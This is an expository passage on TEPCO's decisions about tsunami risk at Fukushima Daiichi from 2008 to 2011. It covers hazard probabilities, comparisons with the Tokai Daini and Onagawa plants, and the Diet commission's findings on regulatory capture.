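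In February 2008 the department prepared papers for a meeting with TEPCO's president, Tsunehisa Katsumata. The papers mentioned a change in the assumed tsunami height and listed measures to examine for keeping the emergency seawater pumps working: more watertight buildings, better seals around doors and pipes, and spare parts for the pump motors. On 7 March Makoto Takao, a manager in the civil engineering group, told colleagues who designed buildings and equipment to expect a tsunami of around 12 to 13 metres. Masao Yoshida, who headed the nuclear asset management department and would be in charge of the plant during the accident, heard the news and remarked that this was considerably higher than before. Takao's superior, Toshiaki Sakai, took the remark as disapproval and told Takao to brief the general manager earlier in future.

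Tokyo Electric Power Services, an engineering company in the TEPCO group, completed the calculation that spring. It placed JSCE's model of the 1896 earthquake along the trench off Fukushima. The simulated tsunami reached 8.4 to 10.2 metres in front of the plant's water intakes and 15.7 metres on the south side of the ground where Units 1 to 4 stood. Even the lowest of these heights was well above the 6-metre cliff edge.

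TEPCO later objected that this model had a magnitude of 8.3, whereas the headquarters had forecast 8.2. By JSCE's formula, the smaller earthquake has about 29 per cent less seismic moment. If the fault's length, width and slip all shrink in the same proportion, each falls by only about 11 per cent. Tsunami height is roughly proportional to slip, so the corrected model would still produce a wave of about 14 metres.

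The civil engineers began studying an offshore breakwater and a seawall on the site. In June and July the company estimated that a seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and considered the effect on the surrounding area.

### The meeting of 31 July 2008

On 23 July Takao met tsunami staff from two other nuclear operators, Tohoku Electric Power and Japan Atomic Power, and from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. He told them that TEPCO was assuming internally that it should take the government forecast into account. On 31 July his group met Sakae Muto, the second most senior person in TEPCO's nuclear division. Muto decided that TEPCO would ask JSCE to study the forecast and would keep the existing design height until the results came in.

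Takao testified in 2018, at the criminal trial of former TEPCO executives, that he had not expected this conclusion and "lost heart". Toshimichi Kaneto, who worked under him, testified that he knew of no technical grounds for overturning the forecast. He assumed that JSCE would also conclude that a large tsunami was possible, and that TEPCO would build its defences somewhat later than planned. Sakai regarded the decision as "buying time".

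The managers above them were more sceptical. Kazuhiko Yamashita, Yoshida's deputy, told prosecutors in 2013 that the 15.7-metre figure had made him very uncomfortable and that he had thought it unrealistic to protect the plant against such a wave. He said Yoshida was at least not in favour of doing so. Yamashita also admitted that the managers had no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers. Yoshida told the government's investigation committee that however often academics called such an earthquake possible, that was not enough to design a plant on. He also called himself "almost an amateur" in the subject.

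A Japan Atomic Power document supports Takao's testimony, which he gave years after the disaster, when he had reason to present his own part in it favourably. The document records what he told the other operators on 23 July, before anyone knew the outcome. Yamashita's admission is also more credible because it reflected badly on him and his colleagues.

Okuyama accepts that managers may overrule specialists, because managers also have to consider costs, the local community and the opinions of engineers in other fields. But he argues that managers who lack the specialists' knowledge must first fully understand the technical judgement, and that the July decision does not seem to have met this standard.

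The way TEPCO worked made such understanding harder to achieve. Reactor engineers, rather than civil engineers, tended to hold the important jobs in the nuclear division. Takao's group seems to have had only two chances to discuss the tsunami risk with Muto. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could talk to senior people in the smoking room.

### How likely TEPCO's engineers thought a flood was

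Muto also saw a tsunami hazard curve that summer, a graph of how often, on average, the sea is expected to exceed each height at a site. Its frequencies came from a survey of experts, including TEPCO's own civil engineers, that gave seismologists' answers extra weight, as JSCE's survey did.

According to the curve, a tsunami higher than the design height of 5.4 to 5.7 metres would occur about once in 1,000 years, one higher than 10 metres once in tens of thousands of years, and one higher than 13 metres, the ground level of Units 5 and 6, once in several hundred thousand years.

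These frequencies are easier to judge over the life of a plant. If the chance in any one year is p, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such tsunami in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The annual probability p of a tsunami above the design height is 0.001, so the chance of at least one in 40 years is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4 per cent. The table uses the same formula for the other figures, with "tens of thousands" taken as 30,000 and "several hundred thousand" as 300,000.

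| Event | Frequency | Chance over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami above the design height | Once in 1,000 years | 3.9% |
| Tsunami above 10 metres | Once in 30,000 years | 0.13% |
| Tsunami above 13 metres | Once in 300,000 years | 0.013% |
| Limit below which designers can generally ignore an event | Once in 1 million years | 0.004% |
| Containment failure at Units 1 to 4, as TEPCO published it | 1.0 to 1.5 times in 100 million years | 0.00004% to 0.00006% |

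Nuclear safety designers commonly ignore events expected less than once in a million years, a limit TEPCO cited in its own analysis of the accident. On the hazard curve, a tsunami that would flood the buildings of Units 1 to 4 was about 30 times as frequent as that limit, and a tsunami above the design height was 1,000 times as frequent.

A reactor's containment is the structure that should hold in radioactive material when the core is damaged. TEPCO had published estimates in 2002 and 2004 of how often the containment would fail, but these covered only accidents that began inside the plant. If a tsunami above 10 metres was almost certain to damage the core and the containment, the rate of containment failure from tsunamis alone would be some 2,000 to 3,000 times the published estimates. It would also be about three times the regulator's rough performance goal of one failure in 100,000 years.

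TEPCO had warnings before the 2008 curve. A trial calculation for Unit 5 in May 2006 had given similar frequencies, and in June 2007 a member of TEPCO's management recognised that the chance of a tsunami above the design height was probably not negligible. TEPCO's estimates of how often a tsunami would exceed the 10-metre ground level at Units 1 to 4 also rose. In December 2004 the company's estimate was slightly less than once in 100,000 years. By the end of 2010 its engineers may have known of an estimate only slightly below once in 10,000 years.

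TEPCO has argued that this method of assessing tsunami risk was still under development in March 2011. The results did depend heavily on which experts took part. But the estimate was 30 times the threshold, so it would have exceeded the threshold even if it was ten times too high. It could also have been too low, because the survey included experts who doubted the government forecast. Anyone who accepted the forecast would have expected a tsunami above 10 metres more often than the curve implied.

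The engineers could also point to how TEPCO treated earthquakes. For the back-check, it had chosen a design earthquake with shaking expected only about once in 100,000 years. Kaneto testified that a tsunami above 10 metres was about equally rare, so it was hard to justify designing for the earthquake but not the tsunami.

### The case for waiting

The managers had some basis for doubting the science. No fault model had been published for the forecast earthquake, so TEPCO had used one from farther north and concluded that it could not verify the result. In its 2012 report, TEPCO called the calculated height unrealistic and said the people involved had thought a tsunami that high had no probability of occurring. That is hard to reconcile with the hazard curve, which included a probability even for a tsunami above 13 metres.

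Shunsuke Kondo was more sympathetic in *Important Lessons Learned from the Severe Accident at Fukushima Daiichi*. He noted that scientists had thought the plate boundary off Fukushima could not produce a giant earthquake, and that seismologists had changed their view of such boundaries only a few years before 2011. He added that nobody had found traces of a past tsunami around the site, although TEPCO did not plan its own survey of the Fukushima coast until after the July decision. Even so, he thought TEPCO's nuclear chief should have considered the cliff edge as well as the design-basis tsunami, because there would always be uncertainty.

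TEPCO also had a practical reason to consult JSCE, since a seawall needs a design height and a company that chooses the wrong one may have to build twice. TEPCO explained that its managers had considered an in-house calculation a weak basis for countermeasures and had thought the public would more readily understand a result based on an academic society's methods. This explanation would be more persuasive if JSCE had been more independent of TEPCO, which had helped run the secretariat that produced the 2002 method.

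Cost and workload were also reasons to wait. Several tens of billions of yen was a large sum to spend on the basis of an unverified calculation, especially while the company's biggest nuclear plant was idle after the Niigata earthquake. The earthquake had also left the department with urgent repairs and new instructions from NISA, and the manufacturers who would have to redesign equipment were also busy.

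These were reasonable grounds for not starting on a seawall in 2008, but they did little to justify leaving the rest of the plant as it was. TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors, stored a spare pump motor or put a generator on higher ground without knowing the exact wave height. Its papers had listed some of these measures that February, and other operators were doing similar work for far less than the price of a seawall. TEPCO took no effective interim measures against a tsunami above 10 metres.

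### The proposal of 2009

TEPCO commissioned the JSCE study in June 2009, almost eleven months after Muto's decision. By then the tsunami specialists were worried about coordination. They could design a breakwater, but they knew little about reactors and could not say how to keep pumps or switchgear working in a flood. Takao wanted a body to coordinate the groups' work, led by someone who understood the safety of the whole plant.

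Kaneto prepared the proposal. On 1 July Sakai warned him that colleagues would oppose it if it came as a surprise, and that he should win over about 80 per cent of the departments before any meeting, informal groundwork known in Japanese as *nemawashi*. Later that month Sakai consulted the manager responsible for protecting equipment against earthquakes, who asked whether Sakai could really take the problem to busy manufacturers while the water level was still undecided. Sakai thought the manager had a point, and the department did not create the body.

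Waiting for JSCE's study also delayed the equipment engineers, who wanted a water level before they started work. The civil engineers could not give them one until the study was finished. Sakai later testified that this was nobody's fault, or partly his own. Yet the specialists had sought the new body because much of the work lay outside civil engineering. A reactor engineer could have asked how to keep one power source dry in any plausible flood without needing JSCE's answer.

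In August 2010, about seven months before the tsunami, TEPCO formed a Tsunami Measures Working Group after the person coordinating the issue became concerned that waiting for JSCE would further delay protective measures.

### Evidence from the Jogan earthquake

Meanwhile, TEPCO was studying a tsunami known to have flooded the plains around Sendai, north of the plant, after the Jogan earthquake of AD 869. In December 2008, Kenji Satake, the seismologist whose work JSCE had used, gave TEPCO a research paper with possible models of the fault. Using these models, TEPCO calculated tsunami heights of about 7.8 to 8.9 metres at the water intakes of its two Fukushima plants.

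Satake and his co-authors wrote in their April 2009 paper that researchers needed to look for tsunami deposits in places such as the Fukushima coast before they could settle on a model. TEPCO added the Jogan earthquake to its request to JSCE and carried out a survey itself. It found sand from the 869 tsunami up to about 4 metres above sea level in northern Fukushima, but none farther south, between Tomioka and Iwaki, and decided that the results did not fit the model. In a chronology published after the accident, TEPCO (2011) noted that it had submitted a paper on the survey to the Japan Geoscience Union, a scientific society.

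The survey counts in TEPCO's favour. A company that had lost interest in the hazard once it complied with the JSCE method would probably not have looked for evidence of a larger tsunami. But the survey was weak reassurance, because a tsunami does not leave sand everywhere it reaches and erosion can later remove what it leaves. The Jogan calculation also undercut the managers' main argument, that the 15.7-metre wave assumed an earthquake with no precedent off Fukushima. It showed that a repeat of a known earthquake could also take the sea well past the 6-metre cliff edge. Correcting the fault model might have lowered or raised the estimate, but in the meantime the plant had little protection if the estimate was even roughly right.

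### February and March 2011

The government's earthquake headquarters was following the same research and preparing a second edition of its long-term evaluation, due in spring 2011, which would take account of tsunami deposits along the coasts of Miyagi and Fukushima. On 22 February Takao emailed Muto, by then TEPCO's chief nuclear officer, about a conversation with an examiner at NISA. The examiner had said that, depending on what the headquarters announced, NISA might issue instructions to operators if it found their plants could not withstand the tsunami. Muto replied four days later that the effect could be huge, and asked Takao to keep in close touch with NISA at every level.

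On 3 March officials from the headquarters' secretariat, at the Ministry of Education, showed a draft of the new evaluation to engineers from TEPCO and other power companies. The officials had written that readers should bear in mind that huge tsunamis had struck the coast from Miyagi to central Fukushima several times. According to TEPCO's record of the meeting, its representatives said they did not intend to deny the science, but that some people quoted such documents selectively to their own advantage. They asked the officials to change the wording, because readers might think that earthquakes like Jogan had occurred repeatedly. By 8 March the officials had added a sentence saying there was not enough data to tell whether such earthquakes had recurred.

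TEPCO maintains that it only asked for an accurate description of the evidence, and the new sentence may well have been accurate. Okuyama objects that a company with a stake in the forecast sought the change in a closed meeting, when it could have commented openly under its own name. Takao's email strengthens this objection. TEPCO knew that the headquarters' announcement could lead NISA to order new defences, and it had already cited scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait. By asking officials to emphasise the uncertainty, it was in effect asking for a document that would help it defend further delay.

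TEPCO explained its calculations to NISA on 7 March, four days before the earthquake. By then it had known about the 15.7-metre result for almost three years. Kobayashi, an official who attended, told a reporter the meeting was polite and perfunctory and lasted 30 or perhaps 40 minutes, according to Associated Press' *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (2012). One of the three diagrams in TEPCO's document showed its estimate of the maximum tsunami under the JSCE method, and the other two showed that newer research suggested a higher one was possible. Kobayashi remembered that the numbers were bigger than those in NISA's earlier assessments.

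## What other Japanese operators did under the same rules

In July 2008, TEPCO decided to keep its design height while JSCE studied the forecast, but this decision did not bind other operators. The closest thing to a controlled comparison in this case is the Tokai Daini plant, on the coast of Ibaraki Prefecture, south of Fukushima. It was run by Japan Atomic Power, a company in which TEPCO held shares. Like TEPCO, Japan Atomic Power answered to NISA, had to complete the same back-check and had to deal with the same long-term evaluation. In December 2008, it began protecting the plant's buildings against a flood.

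Much of the detail comes from a suit that TEPCO shareholders brought against former directors. The Tokyo District Court (Courts of Japan, 2022) and the Tokyo High Court, whose ruling on appeal Courts of Japan also published, largely agreed on what the other operators did but disagreed about what it proves.

### Tokai Daini

On 5 August 2008, five days after TEPCO's decision, Japan Atomic Power's executive committee approved without objection a plan to study defences against the tsunami that the forecast implied. TEPCO's tsunami group also explained its policy to the other operators. In a paper for that meeting, the group conceded that it had no seismological data to refute the forecast. It proposed about three years of research, after which JSCE would revise its method, and wanted the current back-check to use the existing method. The paper also listed the task of carrying out whatever measures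 were possible before the revision.

According to the High Court, people at Japan Atomic Power asked in internal meetings whether it was all right to delay like this and why TEPCO would make such a decision. The company still followed TEPCO on the back-check, planning to leave the forecast out of its report to NISA and to report mainly on a repeat of the 1677 earthquake off Boso. But it kept preparing for the larger tsunami, which was roughly what TEPCO's paper had recommended and TEPCO itself did not do.

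The company was already strengthening the ground at Tokai Daini and planned to pile the leftover mud into an embankment more than 10 metres above the local harbour datum, high enough to keep out the 1677 tsunami. When its engineers moved the model of the 1896 earthquake south, as TEPCO's had, the simulated water reached 12.24 metres, up to about 2 metres above a 10-metre embankment. Partly to avoid redoing the work later, the company added waterproof doors, shutters and low barriers at the buildings. It finished the embankment in May 2009 and the work on the buildings that September.

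The work on the buildings cost 33 million yen (roughly 350,000 US dollars at the time), according to Okuyama, less than one per cent of the tens of billions of yen that TEPCO had estimated for a seawall. In its approval papers, Japan Atomic Power reasoned that extreme flooding of the site would disable the equipment that shuts down, cools and contains the reactor, so the company should keep water out of the buildings that housed this equipment. TEPCO's own flooding studies had pointed to the same danger.

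The District Court found that Japan Atomic Power described the work to outsiders as a precaution against a remote chance. This description and the plan for the back-check report let the company act on the forecast without telling NISA that it accepted it. That protected the plant but did little to help the regulator see that other plants might have the same problem. TEPCO could not claim the same lack of information, because staff of the two companies met often and Japan Atomic Power had told TEPCO that it was considering watertight doors.

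In March 2011 the tsunami rose to only about 5.4 metres above sea level at Tokai Daini, where the main buildings stand at about 8 metres, so no water reached the new doors or the embankment. The plant lost its outside power and depended on three emergency diesel generators, whose seawater pumps stood on lower ground. After Ibaraki Prefecture published a tsunami projection in 2007, the company had raised the wall around those pumps from about 4.9 metres to 6.1 metres. Water still came in through openings that workers had not finished sealing and flooded one pump, which disabled one generator. The other two kept running, and the reactor cooled down safely.

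So a different precaution, which also went beyond what NISA had demanded but was not based on the long-term evaluation, probably protected the plant that day. The prefecture had considered the 1677 earthquake and one like that of 1896, but not an earthquake at the trench off Fukushima. Tokai Daini is good evidence of what an operator could choose to do in 2008, but it provides no evidence of how well the doors would have worked.

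### Onagawa

Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant, north of Fukushima, was the nuclear plant closest to the source of the 2011 earthquake and was hit by a 13-metre tsunami, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. The main buildings stood at about 14.8 metres, but the earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, which left less than a metre to spare. Some seawater still entered a Unit 2 basement from the intake side and disabled two of the unit's three emergency generators. But one grid power line kept working, and all three reactors shut down safely.

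Tohoku Electric chose the height around 1970, when its study of old records and local accounts suggested a tsunami of only about 3 metres. A company committee that included outside specialists settled on a site nearly five times as high. Accounts published since the accident give much of the credit to Yanosuke Hirai, a civil engineer and former vice-president of the company, who is said to have insisted on the height with the Jogan tsunami of 869 in mind. Hirai died in 1986, and the story depends heavily on what former colleagues remembered decades later, so it is hard to establish how much he influenced the decision. At about the same time, TEPCO was lowering its own site to a height of 10 metres, largely to reduce pumping costs.

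Tohoku Electric was not necessarily the more cautious company in 2008. According to a TEPCO briefing paper from that June, Tohoku Electric thought it did not have to plan for the forecast earthquake and intended to consult experts about this view. In August it supported TEPCO's plan to wait. By November, though, TEPCO knew that Tohoku Electric was preparing to include the Jogan tsunami in its back-check report. Tohoku Electric's buildings already stood at 14.8 metres, so it could be relaxed about the new forecast and open about the Jogan tsunami.

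TEPCO's top management heard the comparison directly. At a meeting in February 2009, a vice-president asked how things stood at Onagawa and Tokai. The head of the tsunami group replied that Onagawa had been built high from the start, that Tokai was considering modifications, and that Hamaoka, a plant on the coast south-west of Tokyo, had made some earlier. The High Court took the question to be about progress on the back-check in general, not the forecast, because the forecast did not concern Hamaoka. Even on that reading, the vice-president learned that TEPCO and Tokai's operator still had work to do, and that Tokai's operator was looking into it.

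### Flood doors at Hamaoka and at Fukushima Daiichi

Chubu Electric, which ran Hamaoka, relied mainly on a line of sand dunes 60 to 80 metres wide and 10 to 15 metres high, well above the 8.3 metres it expected a tsunami to reach. It had also fitted the entrances to its reactor buildings with doors that were waterproof to about waist height. In February 2008 it told NISA that, to increase its safety margin, it was dealing with openings in buildings and ducts and considering a barrier around its seawater pumps. A month later, a panel of NISA's advisers asked it to look at what would happen if a tsunami raised the water in its intake tanks, and the company listed the doors among its other measures in its answer.

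The District Court took Hamaoka and Tokai Daini as proof that Japanese operators could think of protections beyond keeping the site dry. The High Court was less convinced, finding it unclear why Chubu Electric had installed the doors at Hamaoka and noting that the company greatly strengthened its waterproofing after 2011. The doubt about Hamaoka seems fair, since Chubu Electric had planned the oldest of these doors by 1978 and a waist-high seal gives limited protection against the sea.

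But TEPCO could draw on its own experience with watertight doors, not just Hamaoka's example. After seawater leaked from a pipe inside Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in 1991, TEPCO fitted watertight doors to some important equipment rooms, so it had already decided that the risk of flooding from inside the plant justified them.

TEPCO could have added a seawall or watertight doors without applying to change the plant's installation permit, because neither counted as an item in it. New generators on high ground might have required an application and a review lasting perhaps a year. But by custom, TEPCO would still have had to explain the work to Fukushima Prefecture and the host towns and obtain their consent, which would have meant telling them why a plant it called safe needed flood protection. Japan Atomic Power may have spoken of a remote chance to avoid the same awkwardness.

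### How far the plants can be compared

Onagawa is a weaker comparison than it first appears. Great tsunamis had struck the Sanriku coast near the plant in 1611, 1896 and 1933, so anyone building there had reason to fear another. The written record off Fukushima contained nothing similar. The JSCE method carried this difference into the design heights, which were about 13.6 metres at Onagawa and 5.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. The method already assumed an earthquake above magnitude 8 off Sanriku, so, as the High Court noted, adopting the long-term evaluation made no difference to a tsunami assessment there. By 2002, the same rule required far more of Tohoku Electric than of TEPCO, and Tohoku Electric met it because of a decision it had made 30 years earlier.

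The tsunami was also lower at Tokai Daini than at Fukushima Daiichi. A tsunami as low as Tokai Daini's would have threatened the seawater pumps at Fukushima Daiichi but stayed well below the reactor buildings. The tsunami that struck Fukushima Daiichi, about 14 metres high around the main buildings, would have gone over a 10-metre embankment at Tokai Daini, and the buildings behind it would have relied on their doors to keep the water out. If the earthquake had ruptured farther south, Japan Atomic Power might now be criticised for spending too little on tsunami protection.

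Japan Atomic Power also had an easier job. It had one reactor to protect, a heap of mud to get rid of, and perhaps 2 metres of water to hold back once the embankment was in place. TEPCO had calculated that water would be 5.7 metres deep at the southern end of its site, with four reactors beyond.

None of this affects the narrower comparison between the two companies' decisions in 2008, which doesn't depend on how high the water rose at either plant in 2011. In August 2008, each company had a calculation showing that the sea could flood its site, and each had agreed to tell NISA about a smaller tsunami for the time being. Japan Atomic Power took cheap precautions while it waited, and TEPCO did not.

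### Would the same measures have saved Fukushima Daiichi?

Exact copies of Japan Atomic Power's doors would probably not have been enough to protect Fukushima Daiichi. The High Court found that the company had not worked out in any detail what its doors had to withstand, and that they were inadequate as watertight protection. In 2011 the water at Fukushima Daiichi was 1.5 to 5.5 metres deep around the main buildings of Units 1 to 4, and 6 to 7 metres deep in places to the south-west.

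TEPCO's other Fukushima plant, Daini, provides a rough test of light sealing. TEPCO had sealed a heat exchanger building there against 1.2 metres of water. The tsunami brought 3 metres, which put two and a half times as much pressure on the foot of the doors, and they broke. TEPCO and its former directors cited this as evidence that watertight doors would not have prevented the accident. The District Court replied that the seals at Daini were designed to stop leaks, not to resist the force of a wave. The reply is sound, but it applies equally to doors fitted without a design load.

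Unit 3 at Fukushima Daiichi had a different weakness. Its two emergency generators were in basement rooms with watertight doors, which kept out the water in the neighbouring rooms. The generators still flooded, because seawater came in through air intakes on the floor above. Protecting a room like this means finding every opening, including those that supply the generator with air.

TEPCO's later work at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant shows how much is involved in protecting a plant's buildings from flooding. Within about three weeks of the accident, TEPCO had coated 83 outside doors with silicone and plugged 69 openings for pipes and cables, but it had not strengthened anything against waves. For lasting protection at Unit 1 alone, it installed 50 watertight doors and sealed 303 pipe and cable openings in the reactor and turbine buildings. The doors took about a year from first idea to completion,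 and the sealing took from April 2011 to February 2012. TEPCO then learned that it also had to allow for water moving between buildings. It began planning additional sealing in April 2012, and that work took about two and a half years, partly because TEPCO had to redo some of the earlier work. The tsunami came 31 months after the July 2008 decision, so TEPCO might have finished the doors and a first round of sealing at Fukushima Daiichi in time, but only if it had started promptly and treated the work as urgent.

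Stronger doors might well have held. The District Court reasoned that engineers working from TEPCO's calculation would have designed for the deepest water it predicted near the buildings, about 5 metres. The usual practice was to allow for three times the pressure of still water:

p = 3ρgh

Here ρ is the density of seawater, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the depth. For 5 metres this gives about 150 kilopascals, or about 15 tonnes on every square metre of door. Designers normally add a safety factor of 1.5 to 2, which would let the doors withstand a depth of 7.5 to 10 metres, more than the actual depth of 5.5 metres.

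The weak step is the assumption that TEPCO would have designed for 5 metres of water everywhere. TEPCO had calculated that the water would arrive from the south and stand only 0.5 to 1.5 metres deep around the northern units. The real tsunami also came straight at the buildings from the sea. TEPCO argued that its engineers would have designed each door for the depth expected at that spot. A door designed for 1.5 metres, even with a safety factor of 2, would withstand only about 3 metres. A tsunami engineer testified that using the greatest depth throughout was sound practice, which shows what a careful company would have done, but it is harder to know what TEPCO would have done.

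Judges have disagreed on whether the accident was avoidable, and the Supreme Court of Japan could not find that a government order based on the long-term evaluation would have prevented it. The High Court also thought it unrealistic that any operator before 2011 would have relied on watertight buildings against water 3 to 5 metres deep without a seawall or breakwater to weaken the wave. Current plans for Tokai Daini, which a working team for Ibaraki Prefecture reviewed in 2022, are consistent with that view. They include a seawall 20 metres above sea level, watertight buildings in case a wave comes over it, and back-up power supplies at 11 metres and at about 23 to 25 metres.

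TEPCO could still have improved its chances without keeping every room dry. Two air-cooled generators, one each for Units 2 and 4, escaped the water on the ground floor of a separate building that held spent fuel. They were useless because their switchgear was in the basement below, behind ordinary doors, and water reached it from the floor above and through cable holes. Units 1 to 4 could pass electricity to one another, as Unit 6 did for Unit 5. Sealing the basement would have given the staff two working generators, but it would not have guaranteed power to the reactors, because the tsunami also flooded switchboards and batteries elsewhere.

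## What the Diet commission found in 2012

Japan's parliament set up its own investigation because the opposition did not trust the government's. Prime Minister Naoto Kan's cabinet had announced an inquiry in May 2011. *Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013) recounts that the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), then in opposition, feared Kan's party would use the inquiry to blame earlier LDP governments, which had promoted building all of Japan's reactors. A member of another opposition party argued that the investigators' independence and powers should be set by law because they would have to question people from the government. Three opposition parties submitted a bill in August, the governing party dropped its objections, and both houses passed it unanimously.

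### How the commission worked

The law took effect on 30 October 2011. On 8 December the heads of the two houses appointed Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan, as chairman, along with nine other members. The Diet had never created an independent commission of this kind. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International described the ten as two doctors, two scientists, two lawyers, a diplomat, a businessperson, a journalist and a local resident. The resident, Reiko Hachisuka, headed the commerce association in Okuma, a town that hosted the plant.

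In six months, the National Diet of Japan's commission interviewed 1,167 people for a total of more than 900 hours. It made nine visits to nuclear plants, including Onagawa and Tokai Daini, sent three teams abroad and received 10,633 replies to a survey of evacuated households. It opened all 19 of its formal meetings to the public and broadcast all but the first online in Japanese and English. The broadcasts totaled nearly 60 hours, according to the commission's full Japanese report, so most of the interviewing took place out of public view.

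The commission could legally demand documents and did so for 13 items, after making more than 2,000 ordinary requests. It could also ask a joint committee of both houses to use the Diet's investigative powers against anyone who refused to help. It never did, because every witness it needed cooperated.

The commission left out several subjects, including energy policy, spent fuel and whether other reactors should restart, because it lacked time or they lay outside its mandate. It could not enter the damaged reactor buildings because of radiation, so it could not determine whether the earthquake had damaged Unit 1. It also did not study whether investors and the stock market could have acted as a check on TEPCO, which is an awkward omission given how strongly it criticized the way the company was run.

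The commission also chose its witnesses mainly from people who held responsible posts at the time of the accident. This choice suited a study of the emergency better than one of decisions made years earlier. Makoto Takao, for example, did not testify about TEPCO's July 2008 decision until 2018. The commission's report is therefore a better source on how TEPCO dealt with its regulators than on how TEPCO's managers and engineers dealt with each other.

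### TEPCO and the ministry

In its English summary, the National Diet of Japan's commission accused TEPCO of obeying and relying on METI instead of fulfilling its responsibilities as a private corporation. It also accused the company of exploiting its cosy relationship with the regulators to "take the teeth out of regulations". These two accusations, which form the commission's main complaint about TEPCO, seem contradictory at first.

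The full Japanese report explains how both could be true. TEPCO had great influence over energy policy and nuclear regulation, but it avoided criticism by letting government offices answer for the decisions. The commission thought this had made the company bureaucratic, with little independence or sense of responsibility. A company in this position helps to keep a rule weak and can then present it as the government's judgement.

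Some of the evidence for TEPCO's deference comes from the accident itself. Pressure was rising in the Unit 3 reactor on the morning of 14 March 2011, and TEPCO recorded that it did not tell the public because NISA had forbidden the announcement. The prime minister's office had asked only to be told what TEPCO was releasing. TEPCO's head office also approved instructions from the NSC's chairman that contradicted decisions made at the plant. TEPCO deferred to officials in these episodes, but it was under extraordinary pressure, so they are weak evidence of how it behaved in ordinary years.

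The commission's account of TEPCO's risk meetings is more revealing, because the company held them when there was no emergency. TEPCO listed the risks that natural disasters might damage public trust in the company and that its reactors might run for less of the time, but it never listed a severe accident. TEPCO explained that the plant's own department handled nuclear safety, so the company did not record it in the central meetings.

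A company can reasonably divide the work this way, but then the people responsible for the whole business never have to weigh the worst harm it could cause against its other concerns. The explanation also doesn't fit the tsunami problem well, because the engineers who calculated the wave worked at head office.

According to the Japanese report, TEPCO saw a business risk in severe accident measures. It feared that adopting them could force it to stop existing reactors or weaken its position in court. The commission found that when someone raised the danger of a tsunami, TEPCO also treated it as a business risk and ignored the possible harm to the public.

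TEPCO had long maintained that its reactors were safe, and it feared that stricter rules would help residents who sued to close them. If the government introduced a stricter rule, those residents could question whether a plant built under the old one had ever been safe enough. The company might also have to "backfit" the reactor, rebuilding parts of it to meet the new standard, and lose income while it was shut down. The same fear of lawsuits would discourage a company from exceeding a rule voluntarily, since opponents could present the extra protection as an admission that the plant had been unsafe. This is an inference from the motive the commission described, but it would help explain why even cheap precautions were unattractive.

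The commission found that the utilities' federation, FEPC, did most of the lobbying. After 2010, for example, the regulators began to favour making severe accident measures compulsory, as other countries had, and the operators lobbied hard through FEPC to slow the change. The commission also concluded that the industry had weakened the revision of the earthquake guideline.

The commission also accused TEPCO of using probability inconsistently. The company cited a low calculated probability as a reason not to prepare for a large tsunami, but argued that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to base safety decisions on. An engineer could honestly consider a method useful but immature, but it is harder to defend trusting it when the result is reassuring and waiting for better science when it isn't.

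### Regulatory capture

The commission called the relationship between the operators and their regulators a typical case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. The Japanese term, *kisei no toriko*, means roughly "captive of regulation". In the Japanese report, the commission said the root cause of the accident was a reversal of roles between regulator and regulated, which had caused supervision of nuclear safety to collapse.

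The commission based this finding on TEPCO's position and the regulators' own interests, not on bribery. TEPCO faced little market competition, knew far more about its plants than the officials who supervised them, and was close to METI, NISA's parent ministry, which also supervised the electricity business. The regulators had approved the existing reactors and might have to defend those approvals in court. Both sides therefore wanted the reactors to keep running and past decisions to look correct.

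This shared interest could operate without lobbying. In 2006 the NSC began revising its guidelines for nuclear emergencies to reflect new international standards. It worried that residents who had repeatedly heard that nuclear power was safe would ask why they needed more protection, and that their doubts might spread to a project to burn recycled plutonium in ordinary reactors. The NSC had not finished the revision when the accident happened. In the commission's survey of evacuees, fewer than 15 per cent said they had received evacuation training for a nuclear disaster, and fewer than 10 per cent said they had been told an accident was possible.

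Questioning also revealed that the NSC had knowingly accepted gaps in "defence in depth", the practice of providing successive layers of protection in case earlier ones fail. The IAEA's version has five layers, but Japan had dealt with only three, leaving out the management of severe accidents and the protection of people outside the plant.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American regulator required every nuclear plant in the United States to prepare equipment and train staff for a total loss of power. NISA learned of these measures, known by their section number as B.5.b, but did not pass them on to the Japanese operators. The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had done so and TEPCO had acted on them. TEPCO cannot fairly be blamed for not copying precautions it had not heard about, but its own flooding studies had shown that the sea could cut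 off the power.

Nuclear Engineering International read the commission's finding of regulatory capture as meaning that NISA in effect let TEPCO regulate itself. That describes the approach to severe accidents well, but the commission's definition of capture, in which oversight "effectively ceases", is too strong for the period as a whole. NISA ordered the back-check in 2006, the regulators were moving towards compulsory severe accident measures by 2010, and in February 2011 TEPCO took seriously the chance that NISA would order new tsunami defences. The industry would not have needed to lobby so hard if its regulator had been fully captive. NISA could still set requirements, but it seldom made the operators meet them on time.

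### The reasons for ignoring a long power loss

The commission's most concrete evidence of collusion concerned station blackouts, in which a plant loses AC power from both the grid and its own generators. Batteries can then run some instruments and controls for a few hours, but staff need to restore AC power before the batteries run down.

In 1993 the NSC held that a station blackout was unlikely and that Japanese plants could endure one for long enough, so it saw no need to plan for a long one. According to the commission's full Japanese report, the NSC had the operators write the reasons for this position. According to the English summary, the regulator first told the operators that they did not have to consider a blackout, then asked them for a report explaining why this was unnecessary. The commission said it obtained the evidence only by using its legal right to demand documents, after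 several requests had failed.

The two editions name different bodies as responsible. The English summary names NISA, which did not exist until 2001. The official Japanese text names the NSC, and its date of 1993 makes sense.

The regulator had already reached its conclusion when it asked the people who would benefit from it for a justification. Regulators often ask companies for technical arguments, which is sensible because the companies have the data, but they normally do so before deciding. Anyone who later read the guideline would have taken the reasoning for the NSC's own.

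A NISA official used the same reasoning later, when the NSC discussed a blackout at a plant in Taiwan. The official assured the NSC that boiling water reactors, the type at Fukushima Daiichi, could generally withstand a blackout for at least eight hours, and that power cuts on the Japanese grid had typically lasted about 30 minutes. But ordinary power cuts are a poor guide to how long a blackout would last if a disaster also destroyed the generators and switchboards inside the plant.

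### What the law required, and what the commission wanted changed

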